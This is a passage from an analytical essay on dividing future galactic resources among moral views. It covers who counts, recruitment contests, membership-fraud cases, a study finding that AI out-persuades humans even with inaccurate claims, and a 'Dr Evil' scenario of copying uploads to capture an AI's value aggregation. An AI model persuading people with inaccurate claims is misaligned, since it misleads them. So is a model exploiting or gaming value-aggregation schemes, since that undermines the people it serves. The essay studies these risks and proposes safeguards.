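Arrhenius favors the all-affected principle, on which everyone whom a decision relevantly affects should have some influence over it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, say that its simplicity attracts many people. Arrhenius supports it with an imaginary referendum in which Americans vote to hold a nuclear test beside the Mexican border, where the wind will carry all the fallout into Mexico. If only citizens count, that decision is impeccably democratic. The all-affected principle would give Icelanders no say over the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, because it doesn't relevantly affect them, but it would give them a say over the teachers' use of hair spray if that destroyed the ozone layer.

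A division of all the galaxies would affect nearly everyone who will ever live, so the principle of counting everyone affected seems to require counting an enormous number of people. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, would not object, because he thinks that in an ideal world there would be no limit on whom a democracy included.

Who should be counted depends on what it means for a decision to affect someone. If a decision affects someone only by changing how her own life goes, then most people alive today have almost no stake in a galaxy a billion light years away, and nearly all the influence should go to the people, animals and digital minds who will live there. If a decision also affects someone who cares about the result, then living believers and nature-lovers should be counted too, and perhaps also dead ones who cared just as much.

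The four-view example counts only living people, which fits neither meaning well. Defenders of this count can say that living people have claims because they could otherwise have tried to reach the galaxies themselves. That explains why living people count, but the same reason applies to many people who are not yet born.

Someone who accepts the all-affected principle must also decide whether everyone it includes counts equally. *The All Affected Principle*, by Angell and Huseby, discusses a rule that weights each person's vote by how much the decision affects her. Under this rule, a future inhabitant of another galaxy would greatly outweigh someone who never leaves Earth. The paper also discusses Goodin and Tanasoca's proposal to give everyone the same total voting power and let each person spread it over decisions as she likes. Someone who cared only about her own town could then save her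 votes for local matters and leave decisions about the galaxies to people who cared about them.

### Adults and children

Living adults are the easiest case, because they hold moral views and can state them. Baum asks whether even psychopaths and serial killers should be included, since some democracies take the vote away from convicted criminals. But somebody would have to decide who is too antisocial to count, and ideas about madness have changed greatly over the centuries. Exclusion is also less necessary if limits on harmful uses apply to every share, because a sadist could then receive a share without being able to use it to hurt anyone.

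Whether to exclude incompetent people depends on the purpose of counting. Some theorists value democracy because it tends to find the right answer. The Enlightenment philosopher Condorcet showed that if independent voters are each more likely than not to be right, a larger electorate is more likely to produce a correct majority. Arrhenius points out that on this theory, the electorate should include people who do better than chance and exclude those who do worse. A defender of equal claims can't exclude anyone on these grounds, because being wrong does not cancel a claim.

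Children do not yet hold moral views, but they will. Baum notes that about a quarter of all people are under 15, which is a large share to leave out. He thinks leaving them out might not matter much if their parents are counted, because parents invest heavily in their children. Still, young people differ from their elders on some moral questions, such as the acceptance of gay people.

Letting parents cast their children's votes would in effect give extra votes to people with large families. Suppose that two billion children join the four-view example, and that the parents of 1.5 billion of them hold the religious view, those of 0.4 billion the common-sense view and those of 0.1 billion the nature-centred view. The religious view's share rises from 55% to 58%, and total utilitarianism's falls from 2% to 1.7%.

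Predicting what an infant would want after reflection also has problems. Yudkowsky worries that a six-month-old's mind contains no wish to become an adult, since that plan exists only in the infant's genes and its parents' minds. An AI that extrapolated the infant's wishes in isolation might turn the infant into something very strange. He suggests that future people might require a six-year-old to reach 18 before deciding what to become.

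The per-person version allows guardians to hold children's shares until they grow up, and an 18-year wait is negligible in a division meant to last billions of years. But more children would be born during the wait, so the register would need a closing date. A baby born the day after that date would have no share, although her claim seems just as good as that of a baby born the day before.

### The dead

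The dead held moral views too. Nobody knows exactly how many people have died, because most of them died before anyone kept records, but the usual estimates are roughly 100 billion. If 100 billion dead people had claims equal to those of the 10 billion living people in the four-view example, the living would control 10/110 of the resources, or about 9%.

Counting the dead would also change the division among views. If 95 billion of them held a traditional religious view and 5 billion a common-sense welfare view, the religious view's share would rise from 55% to 91%. The common-sense view would get 8%, the nature-centred view 0.7% and total utilitarianism 0.2%. These figures are very crude, because many of the dead were children and the single religious view combines thousands of religions whose followers would not have wanted to share resources.

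Bostrom and Shulman think it possible that past generations should benefit equally with the living, and very plausible that past generations should get at least some consideration, such as more than 1% of humanity's total allocation. They argue that people can still benefit the dead by carrying out their wishes, promoting their values or building more or less accurate replicas of them.

The two suggestions would give the dead very different amounts. If humanity received 10% of all resources, the highest of Bostrom and Shulman's minimum levels, it would have 2 billion galaxies. If the dead got 1% of that, they would have 20 million galaxies, or about 20 million stars for each of 100 billion dead people. Each living person would get about 1,000 times as much. With equal shares for the living and the dead, the dead would get 1.8 billion galaxies in total.

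Broome's account of claims gives some support to the smaller figure. If Abram dies before Romeo repays him, Romeo still owes the money to somebody, and a will can direct property after its owner's death. But the dead never owned the galaxies, and nobody promised them any. If people have claims to direct the galaxies because somebody is now about to allocate them, it is hard to see how anyone who died in the Bronze Age acquired such a claim.

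Counting the dead also means counting people who can no longer correct their mistakes. Living people can reflect and change their minds before anyone counts them, but a Roman who thought slavery was natural cannot. Someone would have to predict what he would have concluded after reflection, and no one could ask him whether the prediction was right.

### People who do not exist yet

On the view that a decision affects people by changing their lives, future people have by far the most at stake. They could also outnumber everyone else. Greaves and Ord assumed 70 trillion future people even if humanity never settles space. If each counted equally with the 10 billion in the four-view example, the living would make up about 0.014% of the total.

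Future people will have interests and moral views, but both depend partly on the decision the register is supposed to settle. Suppose the people in each galaxy share its trustees' moral view. Religious and common-sense galaxies have equal populations, utilitarian ones have 10 times as many people, and nature-centred ones have none. The table shows what the population would believe after each division.

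| | Traditional religious | Common-sense welfare | Nature-centred | Total utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies, headcount of the living | 55% | 35% | 8% | 2% |
| Resulting future people | 50% | 32% | 0% | 18% |
| Galaxies, credence rule | 5% | 25% | 20% | 50% |
| Resulting future people | 1% | 5% | 0% | 94% |

A decision-maker who wanted to follow the views of future people would find that 18% of them were utilitarians if she used the first division and 94% if she used the second. If she gave everything to the religious view, all of them would be religious and would approve of her choice. If every galaxy had the same population, the views of future people would exactly match any division she chose. In practice the match would be less exact, because some people leave the faith they grew up in. But she still cannot use the views of future people to decide how to divide the resources,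 because those views depend on the division she chooses.

Baum describes a similar circle with "posthumans", people whom technology has altered so much that they are no longer quite human. A poll found that most Americans opposed a range of enhancements, so an AI that consulted only humans might prevent posthumans from ever existing. An AI that gave posthumans standing might weigh their wish to exist against the human wish to stay the same. Baum finds it ironic that some people who want an AI to follow only humanity's wishes also hope that humanity will become posthuman.

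The circularity is weaker for future people's interests than for their beliefs. Whoever lives in those galaxies will presumably want to avoid suffering and to have some freedom to change arrangements their ancestors made. A decision-maker can protect both interests without knowing what anyone will believe. She can also do so without adding future people to the register, by limiting how the inhabitants of any share may be treated.

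### Trustees for people who cannot vote

Baum thinks that proxies, people who speak for those who are absent, may be the only way to include beings whom nobody can ask. Baum says the hard questions are who should be the proxies and how to find out what they think the absent want. Several writers have proposed such representatives for future generations, and Gillerke, in *Establishing Intergenerational Boundaries*, examines whether the all-affected principle can justify them.

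One option is to spread the proxies equally over the living. If F future people are on the register, each of the N living people casts her own vote and F/N others. View i then gets

(nᵢ + nᵢ × F/N) / (N + F) = nᵢ/N

This is the same share that a headcount of living people gives, so including future people has made no difference. The proxies might vote differently for others than for themselves, but someone who is sure her religion is true will probably think it is best for her descendants too.

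The opposite option is to appoint one guardian or a small panel to vote on behalf of future people. With 70 trillion future people and 10 billion living ones, a single guardian would cast 99.986% of the votes. Her opinions would settle the division as a single decision-maker's credences do under the credence rule, but she would have less reason to admit doubts. Future people could not dismiss her for representing them badly.

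Any proxy from the present generation may also care too little about later ones. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The annual rates ranged from −6%, which makes the future more important than the present, to infinity, which makes it worthless. Much of the variation seems to come from how researchers measured the rate, so whoever chose the method for selecting proxies would strongly influence the result.

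A better arrangement might be to hold some galaxies in reserve and let people claim them as they come into existence. Nobody would need to guess what future people will believe, but the living would still influence who is born to claim the reserve. Baum has since warned, according to *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* from Baum's research organisation, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, that people could change society's combined values by changing who is in society, through fertility policy or even genocide. The reserve would give people another reason to change the population in these ways.

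### Animals and existing digital minds

Animals have interests but, as far as anyone knows, no moral views about the long-term future. Researchers can watch a cow or scan its brain, but Baum points out that they would need sweeping assumptions to infer its values from those observations. It is also unclear which animals to count, since sentience seems to decline gradually across the animal kingdom and the evidence on fish is inconclusive.

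If animals got shares, the division would depend mainly on who their guardians were. Suppose 10 billion animals join the four-view example with one share each. If their guardians follow the nature-centred view, that view's share rises from 8% to 54%. If the guardians are total utilitarians, total utilitarianism gets 51%. The two groups would use the resources very differently, like Tomasik's ecologists and animal welfarists.

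A ban on cruelty that applies to every share would protect animals more reliably than giving them shares of their own. But it would not give them any resources, and Bostrom and Shulman think nonhuman animals should be helped as well as left unharmed. Reserving a minimum share for animal welfare could do that without assuming that animals have views about how future resources should be used.

Existing AI systems may be the reverse case. They can state and defend a moral view at length, but it is uncertain whether they have any interests. Bostrom and Shulman wrote in 2023 that many popular theories of consciousness and moral status are compatible with some existing systems having a small degree of each. They thought these systems resembled small animals more than adult humans in sensory and cognitive capacities, although some already surpassed every nonhuman animal in language and moral argument.

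The ability to state a view is weak grounds for a place on the register. Developers influence what their systems say about morality, so counting the systems would partly mean counting the developers again. Baum reports a stricter test from the legal scholar Hubbard, who would give an AI legal standing if it had complex interaction skills, self-consciousness and the ability to pursue group benefits. Baum thinks the test for having one's values counted should if anything be less strict, because a being doesn't need to be able to function in a court to have its values counted. Yampolskiy would avoid the question by never building machines that deserve standing, which could mean giving up some of the most capable ones.

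Excluding digital minds for being digital would conflict with Bostrom and Shulman's proposed principle that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. They also suggest preserving copies of early AI systems so that people can compensate them later. A decision-maker could do something similar with the register by setting aside a small reserve for existing systems until somebody knows whether they have claims. The reserve would need a fixed size, since software is easy to copy.

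### Whom extrapolated volition includes

In 2004 Yudkowsky chose to count humanity as it exists today in coherent extrapolated volition, with humanity's extrapolated wishes determining whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. An Arbital article that he edited defends this choice. Coherent extrapolated volition would count every living human, including young children, members of uncontacted tribes and any frozen patients whom future doctors could revive. It would leave out other mammals, the dead and intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe.

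The article gives three reasons for leaving out mammals:

- Including them might build in a mistake. If people would come to think on reflection that animals should count, their extrapolated wishes will include animals anyway.
- Animals' extrapolated wishes might be horrible. They could outvote humans and choose a world in which they ruled over other suffering animals.
- Not everyone cares about animals, so those who do should spend some of their own influence on protecting them.

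It also argues that a small group of vegans could be enough to protect animals, because most people would gain little from hurting them in a world of great abundance.

The article admits that the first two reasons would also justify the programmers in leaving out the rest of humanity. If including everyone is right, the programmers' own extrapolated wishes will include everyone, and other people's extrapolated wishes might be horrible too. The article therefore relies mostly on the third reason and on a related point about politics. "Everyone now alive" is a simple boundary that rival groups can all agree on, and it includes everyone who could object to the project, since animals and the dead cannot withdraw their support.

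This is a sensible way to avoid a fight, but a poor account of who has a claim. Infants and uncontacted tribes can't object either. Arbital says that ignoring powerless living people would be more jerkish than ignoring the dead, and that powerless people will be present in the future the AI shapes. But animals are also powerless, and many of them will be present too. Baum warns that denying standing to sentient animals risks atrocities as bad as factory farming or worse. Others defend Yudkowsky's position by saying that few people would accept a system that counted a mollusc's wishes as much as their own.

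The promise that humans can add others later is also harder to keep under a division than under a joint decision. If humanity decides everything together, it can include chimpanzees in the next round, but once 10 billion people each own two galaxies, any newcomer's share has to come out of somebody else's.

Arbital also considers what to do if most people on the register turn out to be "selfish bastards", for example if 90% of humanity would, even after reflection, approve of creating artificial people and hurting them. Under its proposed check, the AI works out what everyone would want, and then what the people who contributed to the project would want. The AI uses the contributors' extrapolated wishes only to accept or reject the first result. If it rejects that result, it repeats the process without the parts of anyone's extrapolated mind that would ignore other people's wishes if they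 had unchecked power. If the new result also goes against the contributors' extrapolated wishes, the AI shuts down.

Removing people's ruthless side is somewhat fair, since anyone who would exclude others has little ground for complaint. But the check gives a veto to people who contributed money or work, weighted by how much they contributed. A poor farmer who had never heard of the project would be on the register but have no say in the veto.

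### Why the credence rule needs no register

The credence rule avoids most of this, because each moral view already implies which beings matter. Total utilitarianism includes future people, a person-affecting view leaves them out, and the nature-centred view extends to forests and rivers. Each view's trustees look after the beings it values. The division doesn't depend on what cows believe or on whether 100 billion dead people are added to the register.

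In the four-view example, suppose that only the nature-centred view and total utilitarianism value animals for their own sake. Together these views receive 10% of the resources under the headcount rule and 70% under the credence rule. Animals would not necessarily be better off under the credence rule, since a utilitarian might replace them with beings that are easier to make happy. But their interests would have influence in proportion to the probability that they matter, however few humans care about them.

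Baum says that if somebody builds a chosen moral view into an AI, only the people who chose it have standing. He adds that people who work on AI are disproportionately men from certain backgrounds. Similarly, under the credence rule, only the decision-maker's opinions count.

If one person's credences decide the division, the boundary problem returns when she is appointed, because somebody has to settle who belongs to the group that chooses her. Averaging everyone's credences instead does not help, because the average also depends on the number of people counted. The credence rule avoids the need for a register of who counts only when the credences of one person or one small panel decide everything.

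## Persuasion and conversion when shares follow numbers of adherents

Closing the register settles who counts, but those people can still change their moral views. Under the headcount rule, anyone who does so moves her share of future resources to her new view, so supporters of any view can increase its share by recruiting. Missionaries and campaigners already work hard to change people's minds, and the rule would greatly increase what they gain by succeeding.

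With N people on the register, each convert moves 1/N of all resources from one view to another, which is two galaxies in the four-view example. Total utilitarianism starts that example with 200 million adherents and 400 million galaxies, so another 100 million adherents would bring it to 600 million galaxies.

Some converts are worth less than others to the view that wins them. If trade works, a linear view can get distant galaxies from people with satiable views in exchange for little, without converting them. Its recruiters gain most by converting adherents of rival linear views, who are probably the hardest people to convert.

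### A contest for adherents

Gordon Tullock, an economist, proposed a simple model of lobbying in 1980 that also suits this rivalry. Suppose that k groups, all equally good at recruiting, compete for resources worth V to each of them, and that each group's share equals its fraction of the total spending on recruitment. If one group spends x and the others together spend y, it is left with

V × x/(x + y) − x

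One more unit of spending brings the group an extra V × y/(x + y)². It should go on spending until this gain falls to 1, which is what the unit costs. The groups are alike, so they all spend the same amount, which means that y = (k − 1)x and x + y = kx. Substituting these gives V(k − 1)/(k²x) = 1, and so

x = (k − 1)V / k²

Together, the k groups spend (k − 1)V/k.

| Number of groups | Each group spends | All groups spend | Each group's share of the prize | Each group's gain after costs |
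|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% of V | 50% of V | 50% | 25% of V |
| 4 | 18.75% of V | 75% of V | 25% | 6.25% of V |
| 10 | 9% of V | 90% of V | 10% | 1% of V |

Every group ends up with the share it would have had if nobody had campaigned, minus what it spent on campaigning, so they would all do better if none of them campaigned. But if nobody else spends anything, a group that spends a little takes the whole prize, so an agreement not to campaign would need someone to enforce it.

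Groups will usually differ in how much they value the prize. If two groups value it at V₁ and V₂, their shares are in the ratio V₁ to V₂, so a group that values the galaxies nine times as much as its rival does gets 90% of them. Defenders of equal claims want each person to have the same influence however strongly she feels, but open campaigning gives more influence to the side that will sacrifice more to win.

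The resources at stake are also far larger than anything the groups own today. If adherents of a linear view valued 20 billion galaxies in proportion to their number, the formula would give a figure larger than the whole world economy, so they would spend everything they could raise. Most people would give up very little now for a galaxy they will never see, so the heavy spending would come from the few who care intensely. Those few would choose many of the arguments that everyone else hears.

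### How conversion differs from the model

People change their moral views much less readily than the model assumes. If only a fraction σ of each view's adherents are open to persuasion, the groups compete for σV instead of V, and their spending shrinks in proportion. If σ is 10%, four equal groups spend 7.5% of V instead of 75%. If the four views in the example split the persuadable tenth equally, they end up with 52%, 34%, 9.7% and 4.3% of the resources. Total utilitarianism more than doubles its share because it wins a quarter of the persuadable people despite its small size. To match the religious view's spending, though, each utilitarian would have to give 27.5 times as much as each religious believer.

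The adherents of a moral view also do not act as one body. All 5.5 billion religious people gain when a missionary makes a convert, but the missionary does the work, so most of them will leave it to others. Churches and political parties have ways of getting members to contribute. The common-sense welfare view has no organisation, and might steadily lose people to views that have one.

The model also treats all spending as waste, although some of it pays for honest argument. Someone who changes her mind after hearing a good argument has learned something, and a decision-maker who doubts the popular views may be hoping for that. Suppose the case for the correct view is twice as persuasive per pound spent as the case for its only rival. Two equally motivated groups still spend the same amount, and the correct view gets two thirds of the persuadable people. But a false view with advertising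 twice as good also gets two thirds.

Groups can spend on force as well as on argument. Forethought mentions the long history of religious conversion by conquest, and argues that pressure to conform outwardly often eventually changes what people really believe. Many countries abolished the slave trade under pressure from Britain, and Germany and Japan embraced democratic values after the Second World War. Few people today regret those changes, but a headcount would reward successful coercion of any kind, as long as the converts were sincere by the time of the count.

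A view can also grow without converting anyone, because children tend to take their parents' view. Suppose that the number of religious people in the four-view example grows by 1% a year while the other groups stay the same size, and that nobody ever changes her mind. After 50 years there are about 9 billion religious people in a population of 13.5 billion. Their view's share has risen from 55% to 67%, and total utilitarianism's has fallen from 2% to 1.5%. (Copying digital minds would be a much faster way to do the same thing.)

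### Public money that follows membership

Some countries already pay belief communities according to how many members they have. The sums are far smaller than the future resources in question, but they create the same kind of incentive to gain members.

Norwegian taxpayers support all religious groups according to their number of members. *Catholic Church appeals reimbursement claim*, from the news site News in English, reports that the Catholic Church there registered 65,500 new members between 2010 and 2014, and received 105.4 million kroner in 2014. The authorities disputed how it had registered 56,500 of them. According to The Local's *Norway's Catholic Church fined for fraud over membership* (2016), prosecutors accused the Diocese of Oslo of searching telephone directories for immigrants with names that suggested they came from Catholic countries, and adding them to its lists, sometimes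 without their knowledge.

In December 2017 the Oslo City Court fined the diocese 2 million kroner and acquitted a former church official. *Catholic diocese convicted of fraud* (2017), also from News in English, calls this a fraud conviction, while the Catholic news agency AgenSIR described the fine as a penalty for lack of control and quoted the diocese's lawyer, who disagreed with it. The diocese also lost a separate case over the money in the appeals court. *Catholics must pay for fraud* (2019), from the same site, reports that the Supreme Court then refused to hear a further appeal, so the diocese had to refund about 100 million kroner of state and municipal support.

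Many of the people the diocese registered from telephone directories may well have been Catholics, but nobody had asked them, and the diocese did not have to persuade anyone. When a share depends on a list, adding names can be much easier than changing minds. The simplest protection is to accept a registration only from the person being registered.

Iceland's government collects a yearly parish fee, even from people who belong to no religious group, and distributes it to religious groups according to their membership. KALW (2015) put the fee at about 40 euros. The Zuists, whose religion takes its gods from ancient Sumer, offered to refund the fee to anyone who joined. Fortune (2015) reported that their stated aim was to make the government repeal every law that privileges religious organisations. They promised to disband once they had succeeded.

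The offer quickly attracted members. Iceland Monitor's *Over 3000 Icelanders turn to Zuist religion* (2016) cites the National Registry's count of 3,176 people who left the national church for Zuism in 2015, about 1% of the country's population. The tax authorities replied that members would owe income tax on any refund. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Zuism Timeline*, the group kept its refund programme after a leadership dispute that ended in 2017, and Zuism appealed most to younger and less religious Icelanders.

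It is unlikely that 3,176 people came to believe in Sumerian gods within a year. Some registered for the money and others in protest, and a register does not show which members are sincere believers.

Rebates would threaten the pooled version of the headcount rule. A view's trustees could offer to return to each adherent, for private use, one of the two galaxies she brings to the pool. Rival trustees would offer 1.5, then 1.9, and people without strong convictions would join whichever view offered the highest rebate. Competition would push rebates up until people controlled nearly all of their own shares, which amounts to the per-person version. Defenders of pooling would therefore have to ban rebates, including disguised ones such as unusually comfortable conditions for a view's own adherents.

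Two small cases cannot show how common such behaviour would be. Norway funds many religious groups, and court news covers the one that got into trouble. On the other hand, larger sums might encourage more of this behaviour. The sums here were small, at about 100 million kroner in total for the Oslo diocese and about 40 euros a year for each Zuist.

### How well AI systems persuade

Persuading someone used to take another person's time, which limited every past campaign. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations in total. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also funded the work.

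In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or one of six AI models. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best professionals and debaters. The debaters also chose the positions and prepared in advance.

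| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Rise in agreement they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online survey workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

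Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by about 7 pence.

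The AI systems' lead over the coached debaters seems to come from speed and volume. The AI systems typically sent 294 words within a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the AI systems had to write at human speed and length, their lead disappeared. Conversations with more checkable factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were linked to about as much persuasion as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

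This last result weakens the hope that the better argument will win more converts. Having more to say seems to matter more than being right, at least over 14 minutes. People who think about a question for years may be better at rejecting falsehoods, but the experiments did not test that.

Participants from the first three experiments, 2,782 in all, rated the same positions again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. In this group, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

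A single conversation changed opinions a lot at first, but only slightly over a longer period. The experiments did not test changes of moral view. Someone may have thought little about a policy before a stranger raised it, but her religion usually comes with a family, a community and lifelong habits. The participants were also paid volunteers from an online panel, and the persuaders were strangers to them. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom people know and trust, and most religious conversion probably happens through such people.

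Still, small lasting effects could add up. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in 1,000 permanently converts someone to total utilitarianism, and that an AI system talks monthly for ten years with everyone who has not yet converted. About 11% would convert, raising the view's share from 2% to 13%. That would take about 1.1 trillion conversations, more than any human organisation could hold.

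Rivals would respond with AI persuaders of their own. In Tullock's model, if every group's persuaders become ten times as effective, neither the shares nor the spending changes, and people hear ten times as much persuasion. If only one of two equal groups has the better system, and it is twice as effective, that group takes two thirds of the persuadable people. Control of the best systems would then matter more than the number of adherents a view starts with. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could influence such contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A developer whose model declined to argue for one religion could change the division of galaxies more than most of that religion's missionaries could.

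### Making recruitment pay less

One remedy is to count opinions as they stood on a past date. If the decision-maker announces in June that she will count the views people held in January, nobody gains by recruiting after the announcement. Announcing a future date would instead lead groups to compete for adherents until that date.

Counting adherents as of a past date, such as last January, is difficult because no records exist of what people then thought about distant galaxies. Pew's estimates cover religious identity, which is at best a rough guide. People would have to report their own past opinions, and recent converts would have a reason to say they had always held their new view. A past date also excludes later changes of mind made for good reasons, though the decision-maker may have wanted to count people's views after reflection. It also preserves any gains that views made through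 earlier campaigns and conquests.

Counting only people who were alive on a past date, while letting them change their views, is more practical. Governments already know roughly who was alive in January. This rule would stop groups from gaining shares through higher birth rates, but they could still gain by converting people.

Averaging over a long period deals with conversions that do not last. The share of view i would be

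share of view i = (1/T) × (the sum, over T years, of the fraction who hold view i in each year)

Suppose a campaign wins over 10% of humanity for one year. If the only count takes place that year, the campaign gains 2 billion galaxies. If the count is an average over 50 years, it gains 40 million. Given how fast opinions drifted back in the follow-up survey, averaging would remove most of the reward for a last-minute campaign.

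Averaging yearly counts over 50 years may not reduce the total amount that groups spend, however. If persuasion wears off within a year, each year's count becomes a separate contest for 1/50 of the prize. Four equal groups would spend three quarters of that each year, and so three quarters of the whole prize over 50 years, the same as with a single count. Averaging protects against flukes, but groups will stop only the persuasion that costs more than it returns.

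A waiting period might do better. The officials could accept a change of view only if the person confirms it a year later, without further contact from the recruiter. In the experiments, about a seventh of the AI systems' effect remained after 5 to 10 months. The no-contact condition would be hard to enforce, since a recruiter could work through the convert's new friends.

Both remedies make a lasting convert more valuable than a temporary one, so they reward methods that make leaving hard. Bostrom and Shulman worry about pressure from employers, religious authorities, political movements, friends and family to become extremely loyal to a faction. They also expect technologies that act directly on human motivation. A person might agree to a change without foreseeing its drawbacks, and afterwards not want to reverse it. They suggest stricter standards for informed consent and restrictions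 on certain kinds of mental modification. For digital minds, they suggest letting an earlier saved copy observe a change's effects and then approve or veto it. Humans have no saved copies, but a person could record in advance which changes of mind she would want others to treat as a warning sign.

A secret ballot would help against bribery and pressure. If nobody can see which view a person declares, a group cannot check that someone it paid declared the view it paid for, and a family cannot punish a daughter for declaring that she has left the faith. The Icelandic refunds depended on a list of members, but in the pooled version trustees would need only the number of people who declared their view, and could spend the galaxies without learning who those people are.

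Secrecy does not affect persuasion that works, but limits on AI could. Bostrom and Shulman propose restricting the use of extreme persuasive abilities until people have better defences. They would then let people deal with highly persuasive AI systems through special interfaces or "guardian AIs", which could help a person evaluate other AI systems' arguments. They also suggest norms or laws against deceit by AI systems.

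The experiments suggest capping the speed and length of messages, since AI systems under such a cap did no better than well-coached debaters. The law would also have to limit how many people a campaign may contact, because a campaign could otherwise run a billion slow conversations at the same time. Labelling messages as AI-generated seems less promising, since Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier research did not find that labels made them less persuasive.

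Guardian AIs also raise the question of who builds them. A church might offer its members a guardian that screened out every argument against the faith, and many members would be glad to have it. Bostrom and Shulman similarly suggest that if AI systems trained for accuracy concluded that a religion's core factual claims were false, its believers might reject those systems and demand ones that shared their beliefs. They see more hope in an early agreement, because before anyone knows what a neutral and accurate system would conclude, each side expects to be proved right and so has a reason to support building one.

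Any limit strong enough to stop manipulation will also stop some good arguments. In the Roman world, a ban on mass persuasion would have protected the consensus in favour of slavery. Rules against lying, bribery and coercion stop fewer good arguments than rules against persuasion in general, and they cover most of what went wrong in Oslo.

### One mind to win

Under the credence rule, gaining a convert increases a view's share only if the decision-maker takes the view's popularity as evidence that it is true. Otherwise, the rule gives adherents no reason to raise birth rates, fill membership rolls or offer rebates.

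If shares followed the decision-maker's credences instead, the groups would compete to change her opinions. Raising her credence in the religious view from 5% to 10% would bring it another 1 billion galaxies, as many as 500 million converts would bring under the headcount rule. If her credences were proportional to the effort each side put into persuading her, Tullock's formula would apply unchanged, and four equal groups would again spend three quarters of the prize. They would spend it on influencing her teachers, advisers and friends, and some would try bribes or threats.

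Billions of people make different mistakes, and some of these cancel out in a count, but the mistakes of one person dividing resources by her own credences would not. Expertise might not protect her much from AI persuasion either. In one study, AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who already knew more about an issue, compared with 7.0 points among those who knew less.

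She is much easier to protect than 10 billion people. Courts already restrict who may speak to jurors, and judges have to publish their reasons. She could hear the best case for every view from people who were not allowed to meet her privately, and publish a record of every contact and every change in her credences. A panel of 20 would add some protection. If its members' credences were averaged, a campaign that moved one of them by 5 percentage points would gain 50 million galaxies instead of 1 billion.

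She could also write down her credences and seal them before anyone knew that she would have the job. This would protect the credence rule from later persuasion, as counting adherents at a past date protects the headcount rule from later conversion, and dating one document is far easier than dating the opinions of everyone alive. The groups would then compete over who gets appointed. Choosing her by lot would remove that contest but give campaigners a reason to influence everybody who might be chosen. If the lot covered the whole register, each person's credences would have a 1/N chance of settling the use of all the resources, and recruiters would again have reason to try to persuade 10 billion people.

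## Copied digital minds as new adherents

Recruiters compete for a fixed number of people, most of whom will not change their moral views. Copying digital minds (AI systems with minds of their own, or human minds running as software) avoids both limits. Shulman and Bostrom point out that software can be copied quickly, easily and exactly, as long as there is hardware to run it on. If the headcount rule counted every copy as a person, a group could gain adherents by buying computers to run more copies.

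### What a copy adds

A convert leaves the size of the register unchanged, while a copy makes it longer. If adherents of view i add x copies who share their view, and nobody else does anything, then

share of view i = (nᵢ + x) / (N + x)

If a view has nᵢ of the N total adherents, they need to make x = (t × N − nᵢ) / (1 − t) copies to reach a share t. In the four-view example, the 200 million total utilitarians need (5 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 9.6 billion copies to go from 2% to 50%, or 48 copies each.

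| Copies of total utilitarians | Total utilitarianism | Traditional religious | Common-sense welfare | Nature-centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 55% | 35% | 8% |
| 1 billion | 10.9% | 50% | 31.8% | 7.3% |
| 9.6 billion | 50% | 28.1% | 17.9% | 4.1% |
| 88 billion | 90% | 5.6% | 3.6% | 0.8% |

A convert raises a view's share more than a copy does, because a rival view loses an adherent. Total utilitarianism could reach half the galaxies with 4.8 billion converts, but would need 9.6 billion copies. Those copies would still raise its holding from 400 million galaxies to 10 billion, a gain of one galaxy per copy. They may also cover their own cost. Shulman and Bostrom expect hardware to multiply as long as its output pays for making it, so a group could put its copies to work and spend the earnings on more copies.

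Copying could also be very fast. In the earlier example, a religious population growing by 1% a year took 50 years to increase its view's share by 12 percentage points. If a single digital mind were copied so that the number of copies doubled every month, there would be more than 9.6 billion copies in under three years.

Copies are more reliable adherents than converts or children, since each copy starts with exactly the opinions of its original. Selfish aims are an exception. Bostrom and Shulman say that copying produces identically motivated agents when the goals do not refer to the agent itself. Copies of a total utilitarian all want the same happy universe, but a copy of a tycoon who wants to own the galaxies wants to own them in the tycoon's place. Copying therefore favours people with impartial aims and no upper limit on what they want, who already had the most reason to compete for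 distant galaxies.

If every group copies its members as fast as it can, the original 10 billion people become a negligible part of the register, and each view's share approaches its fraction of all copies. This is Tullock's contest without the people whose refusal to be persuaded kept spending down. People who don't want to copy themselves, or can't afford to, would lose nearly all of their share.

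### Dr Evil's trillion copies

Critics of Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI acts on humanity's idealized wishes, illustrate the danger with a villain, Dr Evil. His rivals are about to switch on an AI that gives every human equal weight. He can run a human mind on a computer, but too slowly to compete with them, so he uploads himself and makes a trillion copies. He can store only a few hundred separate minds, but identical copies compress into little more space than one. He gives each copy a slightly different experience before storing it, to make it harder to dismiss them as a single mind. His copies would have 99% of the weight against the 10 billion people in the four-view example.

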